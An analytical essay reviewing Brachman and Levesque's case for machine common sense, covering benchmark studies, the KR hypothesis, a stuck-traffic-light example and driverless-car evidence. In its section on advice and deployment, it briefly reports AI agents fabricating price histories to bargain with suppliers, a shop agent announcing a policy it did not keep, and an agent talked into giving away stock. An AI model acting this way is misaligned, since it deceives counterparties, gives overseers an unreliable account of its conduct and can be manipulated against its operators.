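Brachman and Levesque ask what would count as a test for common sense but do not propose one. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that benchmark designers begin by explicitly defining the ability, what it excludes and what behaviour should reveal it. By that standard, a test based on Brachman and Levesque's definition would have to check whether a system uses everyday knowledge to reach a goal, whereas most existing benchmarks consist of questions to answer.

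Some of those questions don't concern commonsense knowledge. For *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), Do, Li and colleagues had three postgraduate researchers label 100 questions each from two popular datasets, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. They judged that 27% of the first sample and 56% of the second needed some other kind of knowledge, such as whether electrons are smaller than mesons. The margins of error were about ten points. The most useful signs of commonsense knowledge were that it rests on shared belief rather than proof and that people can get it from their own experience, which fits the word "experiential" in Brachman and Levesque's definition.

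Mixing commonsense questions with other kinds affects benchmark scores. On larger samples of 300 questions per dataset, three of the four language models that Do and colleagues tested did about four to seven points worse on the commonsense questions than on the others, while ChatGPT showed no consistent gap. Which questions count as common sense is partly a matter of opinion, though no reasonable definition would include questions about mesons. Davis, whose complaints about benchmarks prompted the study, thinks the boundaries between kinds of knowledge are too vague to be worth making precise.

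A benchmark with flawed questions could still be useful if its scores predicted how models do elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this by testing 23 open-weight models from six families on four standard benchmarks and a revised version of each. The benchmarks cover ambiguous pronouns, plausible continuations of everyday events, social situations and the use of physical objects. Researchers had made the revised versions by removing or rewording questions, and Gevers and Daelemans were part of the team that revised one of them. They then compared the scores with results on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as working out what someone wrongly believes, recognising sarcasm or following a sequence of physical changes.

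A large model may do well on everything, which would make any two tests look related. To allow for this, Gevers and Daelemans added three control tests, on grammar, advanced science, and mathematics and logic. They fitted a formula to five families of models and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. They did this first with only model size and the control scores as inputs, then with the commonsense scores added. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a formula no better than guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse than guessing the average.

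Adding the commonsense scores raised R² for accuracy from about −0.28 to 0.48 on the task about false beliefs, and from 0.04 to 0.45 on the task about physical changes. The benefit was smaller but consistent on a task about what a sentence presupposes. On three other tasks, it depended on how Gevers and Daelemans scored the answers. For sarcasm and for a test of pragmatic reasoning called CEI, every prediction was worse than guessing the average. The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals, and benchmarks did not predict best in their own domain. Overall, pairs of tests on the same kind of common sense correlated less than pairs on different kinds.

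No correlation remained statistically significant in a stricter analysis that held model size, model family and the control scores constant, but with only 23 models, this analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Some of the tasks were also very small (CEI had 31 items). The models date from 2022 to 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the best systems of 2026. Gevers and Daelemans recorded which of the given options each model gave the highest probability, without having the models write answers or reason beforehand.

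More important for Brachman and Levesque, all eight other tasks were multiple-choice questions about text, so the study tested only whether scores on one kind of quiz predict scores on another. The benchmarks often failed to predict even those scores, so developers have little basis for treating a high score as evidence that an agent will act sensibly.

Some tests require action, but each covers only part of common sense. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) examines language models in the Animal-AI environment, where an agent moves through a simulated 3D space. The environment has 300 tests, each in three variants. The agent may have to remember where an object went out of sight or use a tool to reach it. These tests cover the use of physical knowledge but not knowledge about people.

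For adults, Brachman and Levesque point to Robert Sternberg's work on "practical intelligence", which Sternberg equates with common sense. Sternberg's group gave people descriptions of awkward situations, often at work, and had them rate possible responses. Such tests could provide a human standard for practical judgment, which most AI benchmarks lack. But knowing how to handle a difficult boss or lead a platoon is partly what Brachman and Levesque call expertise, and rating a response is not the same as acting on it.

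### Advice and the case against deployment

Brachman and Levesque write that "no system that purports to be autonomous should be deployed without common sense", because autonomous systems have to give reasons for what they do and take advice when necessary. They complain that self-driving cars could not explain their behaviour to drivers and that drivers could not correct the cars with advice.

The best support for the rule comes from rare events. Delgrande and colleagues, drawing on the book, note that each exception may be very unlikely even when at least one is fairly likely to occur. Suppose, for illustration, a car could meet any of 1,000 kinds of odd event, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given trip. It would meet at least one on almost 10% of its trips. Its designers couldn't foresee them all, so the car needs some general way to handle unforeseen events.

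As stated, however, the rule is too broad. Brachman and Levesque concede that brittleness may not matter for a program that only plays chess, and the same is presumably true of a machine in a closed part of a factory. They also give no threshold, although common sense comes in degrees, and without a valid test a regulator could not say whether a system had enough. Even in the open world, a system that sometimes fails absurdly might cause less harm overall than the people it replaces. Whether that would justify deploying it depends on how bad the failures are and whether a person can step in, and the paper discusses neither.

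Common sense would not be enough for safe deployment either. The AI agents in a simulated business used everyday knowledge quite effectively when they made up price histories to bargain with suppliers.

The demand that systems take advice is easier to check. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car that the light isn't broken and the street is closed for a parade. The car has to understand the sentence, decide whether to believe the passenger, drop its plan to cross at the next intersection, and remember the parade until the trip ends, but not for months afterward. Early systems failed at the first step unless a programmer translated the advice into code. Language models can usually manage that step, which brings them closer to McCarthy's advice taker than any earlier system.

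The later steps are less reliable. Anthropic's shop agent understood an employee's objection to staff discounts and announced that it would end them, but it did not keep acting on the objection. The agent in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom trial had the opposite fault and let journalists talk it into giving away its stock. An agent that follows whatever it hears last can be misled as easily as it can be corrected, so taking advice well already requires some common sense about who is giving the advice and why.

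Explanation has a similar problem. A system that reasons in logic can produce the proof behind its decision, but Delgrande and colleagues warn that such proofs may be too long or difficult for anyone but a specialist. Language models give explanations that anyone can read, but these can be unreliable. The shop agent's announcement about discounts was clear, but it was a poor guide to what the agent then did.

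### Who took up the agenda

Later researchers have mostly adopted the paper's definition of common sense but not its research programme. Collier and colleagues adopted the definition as a distant goal before testing something narrower. Delgrande and colleagues quote the book's version, but they use it to define commonsense reasoning, which is only one of the five areas. Chaudhri and colleagues cite the paper once, for the point that AI researchers have not settled how far a system can get without the kind of knowledge in Cyc. Their workshop then called for a new store of curated knowledge, which Brachman and Levesque consider useful but insufficient.

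No workshop, funding programme or research group appears to have taken up the whole agenda. DARPA's programme came closest in scale, but it started earlier and treated common sense as a set of services. A shortage of researchers may be part of the reason. Delgrande and colleagues report that knowledge representation has fewer academic posts and attracts fewer students and researchers because of the success of machine learning. Brachman and Levesque addressed AI researchers in general, but their agenda drew most heavily on work in that field.

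## How "Machines like Us" proposes to build common sense

"Toward a New Science of Common Sense" leaves open how to build an agent with common sense. In *Machines like Us* (MIT Press, May 2022), Brachman and Levesque propose that engineers write everyday knowledge down as symbols and have a program compute with those symbols to decide what to do.

The book covers some areas of the paper's agenda much more fully than others. Three chapters deal with knowledge, three with reasoning and planning, and one with steps toward implementation. A chapter on trust covers giving reasons and taking advice. No chapter is about learning, which is a large gap because Brachman and Levesque write in the paper that people learn most of their common sense from experience.

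### The KR hypothesis

Brachman and Levesque call their central assumption the KR (knowledge representation) hypothesis. It goes back to the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Smith, whose wording Delgrande and colleagues reproduce. According to Smith, any intelligent machine will contain structures that an outside observer would naturally read as statements of what the machine knows, and these structures will help cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

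The causal requirement is the hard part. Suppose a car's computer stores the sentence "traffic lights sometimes break". If the hypothesis describes the car correctly, deleting that sentence should change what the car does, and so should adding a new one, without anyone rewriting the program. If an engineer deletes the sentence and the car still handles broken lights as before, the sentence wasn't causing that behavior.

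In Smith's version, intelligence requires such symbols. The design in the book depends only on the weaker claim that symbols are enough to build common sense. A machine that had common sense without the symbols would refute Smith's version but not the weaker claim. Only repeated failure to build common sense from symbols could discredit that. Brachman told TechTalks that the proposal is a hypothesis that researchers may disprove. He described the next step as an experiment in which researchers would build the knowledge bases and have systems use them to deal with everyday surprises. He did not name a result that would count as failure.

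### The world model and the conceptual model

In the proposed design, a *world model* records which things exist now and what properties they have, for example that a certain car is at a certain intersection. A *conceptual model* holds general ideas about the kinds of things that can exist, and the system uses it to classify the things in the world model.

The conceptual model rests on very general assumptions, which Kautz summarises in his review. There are physical things, such as owls and lakes, and non-physical things, such as numbers and beliefs. Things begin and cease to exist. Some of their properties are fixed, and others change over time as a result of events. Brachman and Levesque then add everyday ideas about physical objects, other people's minds, and causes. Kautz remarks that readers may find all this too obvious to state, but a computer program contains none of it unless someone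 puts it there. A payroll database, for example, is built on the assumption that there are employees and that each has a salary, and it contains nothing else about what people or money are.

More specific concepts come with typical properties, which individual cases may lack. A birthday party typically takes place on or near the birthday and includes games, cake and singing. Sarah held hers a month late. In ordinary logic, her party would contradict a rule that *every* birthday party falls near the birthday. The system designed in the book records her party as an exception and keeps the typical date as the default for other parties.

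The system reasons bottom-up from an observation to an interpretation of it, and top-down from a goal to a plan. Kautz thinks a moderately proficient programmer could turn the book's algorithms into working code without much trouble. The 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc suggest that filling the conceptual model would take far more work.

### The light that stays red

The book's example of a stuck traffic light shows how these parts are meant to work together. In the version Penguin Random House uses to describe the book, a self-driving car goes to collect its owner's groceries. It drives better than its owner, but it waits indefinitely at a light stuck on red.

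To do better, the car would need a world model with entries roughly like these (the notation is simplified and only illustrative):

`at(car, crossing)`, `colour(light, red)`, `beyond(shop, crossing)`, `today(4 July)`

It would also need a conceptual model with generalisations such as the following:

- A red light typically turns green within two minutes.
- A traffic light is a machine. Machines typically work, but a broken one may stop changing.
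- A parade typically takes place on a holiday, includes a marching band and closes several neighbouring crossings.

The car's plan is to drive to the crossing, wait for green, cross, and pick up the groceries. Waiting makes sense only because red lights typically turn green soon. When the light is still red after five minutes, that expectation has failed, and the plan has no step for this case.

The system now searches its conceptual model for something that would make a permanently red light unsurprising, and finds that a broken machine would. It records in the world model that the light is broken, which implies that waiting longer is pointless. This implies nothing about the light one block away, because that is a different machine. The planner therefore replaces the wait with a U-turn and a crossing at the next intersection.

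If the car also detects a marching band and the date is 4 July, a parade is a better explanation, and the system records a street closure instead. The closure probably includes the next intersection, so the U-turn plan would fail too. The planner has to avoid the parade altogether or switch to another shop, which it can do because the owner wanted groceries, not that particular shop.

A programmer could handle the broken light with one rule, that a car should try the next crossing after five minutes at a red light. But that rule would send the car into the parade. The best reason for having a system look for explanations seems to be that an explanation implies which other expectations the system should give up.

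### Kautz's objection and the odds of a parade

The general method Kautz wants for picking the most likely explanation is reasoning with probabilities. He says earlier researchers who relied on typical properties and defaults alone failed because they needed explicit rules to break ties between every pair of competing explanations under every possible condition, and the number of rules became astronomical. Cyc's method of preferring the more specific argument wouldn't decide between a broken light and a parade, because neither is a special case of the other.

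A calculation with invented numbers shows what probabilities would add. Suppose a light has been red for five minutes and the only possible explanations are a fault and a parade. On an ordinary day, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a fault. On 4 July, the odds of a parade are 50 times their usual value. The driver would hear a band 80% of the time if there were a parade and 1% of the time if the light were broken, so hearing one multiplies the odds of a parade by 80.

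| What the driver knows | Odds, parade to fault | Chance of a parade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 4 July | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| Ordinary day, band playing | 80 to 99 | 45% |
| 4 July, band playing | 4,000 to 99 | 98% |

Two multipliers cover all four situations, and the method helps more as clues are added. Twenty clues that may each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, but the driver would need only about twenty multipliers. This works only if the clues are independent once the explanation is fixed, and here they probably aren't, because bands play in parks on 4 July whether or not there is a parade on this street. If the driver had a 10% chance of hearing a band that day even with a broken light, the chance of a parade would fall from 98% to about 80%. Kautz recommends Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, because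 they record which facts depend on which others.

However, the driver doesn't need to know whether the figure is 80% or 98%. Suppose that going around the parade takes three extra minutes, while trying the next crossing and finding it closed wastes ten. Going around is then the better choice whenever the chance of a parade is above 30%. A rough ranking of explanations would usually be good enough, which suits a theory that treats common sense as quick and approximate. But the ranking would still depend on likelihood, so a weaker form of Kautz's objection stands, and the book's defaults would need at least a crude measure of how common things are.

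Bayesian networks can compare the likelihood of a parade and a fault only if a person or another process has put parades into the network. They don't explain how a system with millions of concepts would choose the few worth comparing at a red light.

### The argument from rare events

Brachman and Levesque go to this trouble, rather than have a car learn from records of other cars' trips, because they think so many different things can happen that internalising the past "won't cut it". Rare events can be common taken together. In one illustration, 1,000 kinds of odd event, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per trip, disturb almost one trip in ten.

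This doesn't yet show that learning from data must fail. A company whose cars made a million trips would see each of those 1,000 kinds about 100 times and almost certainly miss none. The argument requires far more kinds of surprise. With ten million kinds, each with a 1 in 100 million chance per trip, one trip in ten would still be surprising, but after a million trips the company would have seen only about 1% of the kinds.

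In a 2017 book excerpt published in Nautilus, Levesque made a related point about how sampling can mislead. He imagines someone estimating the average of a trillion numbers by drawing some at random. Most of the numbers are tiny, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion, which raises the true average to about 100,000. The sample average is 100 after ten draws and has settled at 10,000 after a billion, so it seems safe to stop. But the next draw is one of the 1,000 huge numbers, and the average jumps to 100,000. If the numbers were yearly deaths from a new technology, proposed as a remedy for a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, that one draw would change the estimate from fewer deaths than the problem causes to more, and so reverse the decision to adopt it.

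Both versions are convincing about a system that can handle only what it has already encountered, but less so about one that generalises. A neural network trained on cyclists, prams and wheelchairs may cope with its first pedestrian pushing a wardrobe on wheels, in which case the wardrobe hardly counts as a new kind of event. A symbolic system also depends on the past, since its engineers can only write down concepts they already have. Brachman replies that symbols let a system combine familiar ideas in new ways. That is a real advantage, but we need experiments, rather than counts of rare events, to find out whether neural networks can do the same.

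### Whether the KR hypothesis has an alternative

Brachman and Levesque write in the book that there is so far no alternative to the KR hypothesis for common sense in AI. As Kautz presents their argument, people can talk about what they know and what others believe, consider what would happen if things were different, and learn about the world by reading strings of symbols. These abilities would make sense if people store knowledge symbolically and reason with it.

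Language models have weakened this argument. They too can discuss beliefs, consider hypothetical cases and take in facts from text, although nobody wrote their knowledge down in a symbolic language. As agents, they use everyday knowledge to run small shops. Their performance is uneven, but they handle a much wider range of situations than any system built on Cyc or on the book's design has. It would be a stretch to say they have fully achieved common sense, but an alternative only has to be a serious rival, and they are one. The claim that there are "so far, none" therefore no longer holds.

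Smith's stronger claim is harder to judge, because language-model agents also write things down. An agent that makes a note to stop offering discounts has written something an observer would read as knowledge. If the note then changes what the agent does, it also meets Smith's causal requirement. The short-lived announcement about discounts by Anthropic's shop agent met only the readability requirement. But most of what a language model has learned is in its billions of numerical weights, and it is unclear whether those contain anything an observer could read as separate statements. Delgrande and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the hypothesis, call it an open question whether general intelligence must be based on knowledge in this sense.

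Brachman's position has softened. In the 2022 interview with TechTalks, he said that neural networks pick up correlations without developing concepts, and that he expected them to remain important mainly for perception. After ChatGPT appeared, TechTarget reported that he and Levesque were "cautiously excited" about language models, which could find connections in large amounts of text that the two could only speculate about when they wrote the book. Levesque still objected that nobody understood how the models arrive at particular answers, and Brachman called the book "a good start" on a much larger job.

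In the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (May 2024), Brachman credited both Cyc and ChatGPT with commonsense reasoning in limited ways. Asked whether neural networks would ever achieve common sense, he said it was "not inconceivable" that a purely neural system could behave sensibly overall, though current ones would need additions, possibly based on different technology. He imagined a system of several components that share information, with reasoning methods less strict than deduction.

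One of Brachman's reasons is that a system has to isolate the particular belief that advice is about in order to take the advice, and he found it hard to see how current networks could do that. A user can partly work around this by typing a correction into a language model's prompt, where it can influence the answer without anyone locating the old belief. But the weights stay the same, so the model may return to its old belief once the correction is no longer in the prompt. A symbolic system could delete the sentence that states the old belief, although it would then have to find every conclusion it had drawn from that sentence.

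The KR hypothesis could mean that common sense requires symbols, or only that symbols are one workable way to build it. His 2024 answer is hard to reconcile with the stronger reading, because he now allows that common sense might not require symbols. It fits the weaker reading well. That reading is easier to defend, but it gives researchers less reason to choose symbols over a neural network that already works fairly well.

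### What driverless cars show

Brachman and Levesque's favourite example is the self-driving car. The month *Machines like Us* came out, the Daily Beast ran their article *We Can't Trust AI Until It Learns Some Common Sense* (2022), introducing it with the claim that self-driving cars must learn to think like humans before people can rely on them. Companies deployed the cars without waiting for that, so there is now evidence of how they perform.

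A 2023 accident in San Francisco fits the warnings in "Machines like Us" well. According to TechTarget, another car struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet because it failed to recognise that someone was caught in its wheels. Cruise recalled its whole fleet. In the book's terms, the car's world model no longer included a person who still existed, whereas a human driver would ask where the pedestrian had gone before moving again. One accident is little evidence of how often such failures happen, though.

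The results are very different for Waymo, the company that has published the most evidence. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence against the claim that cars must think like humans before anyone can rely on them, at least if relying on a car means being less likely to get hurt. It also casts doubt on the argument from rare events. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, so if one in ten involved a surprise, that would be about 50,000 surprising rides a week. Either the cars handle most surprises acceptably, or most surprises, like a squirrel holding a thimble, require no response. Anyone using the argument should therefore count only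 surprises that require a driver to act differently.

The crash figure doesn't show that Waymo's cars have common sense. Human drivers cause many crashes because they are tired, drunk or distracted, and a car can avoid those crashes without understanding anything about parades. A car that waits forever at a broken light also causes no injury, so the failure Brachman and Levesque describe could happen often without showing up in the figure.

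Waymo suspended freeway driving in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed it in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department acted after repeated incidents in active work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions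 or injuries, so the ban is compatible with the safety record.

Roadworks are not rare, and Waymo had known about the problem since at least May. The incidents are therefore evidence of brittleness, but they are poor evidence for the argument from rare events, which concerns things nobody could have prepared for. The reports also don't establish why the cars drove into the roadworks. If the sensors missed the cones or the map was out of date, the fault lay in perception or data, and better everyday knowledge might not have helped.

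The police traffic break is closer to what Brachman and Levesque have in mind. A car could identify all the patrol cars and still treat them as slow vehicles to overtake. A human driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably guess that the police officers are spread across the lanes because they want everyone to stay behind them. But Waymo could also add a specific rule about patrol cars, or train on more examples of traffic breaks, so even this case doesn't show that the cars need the book's design.
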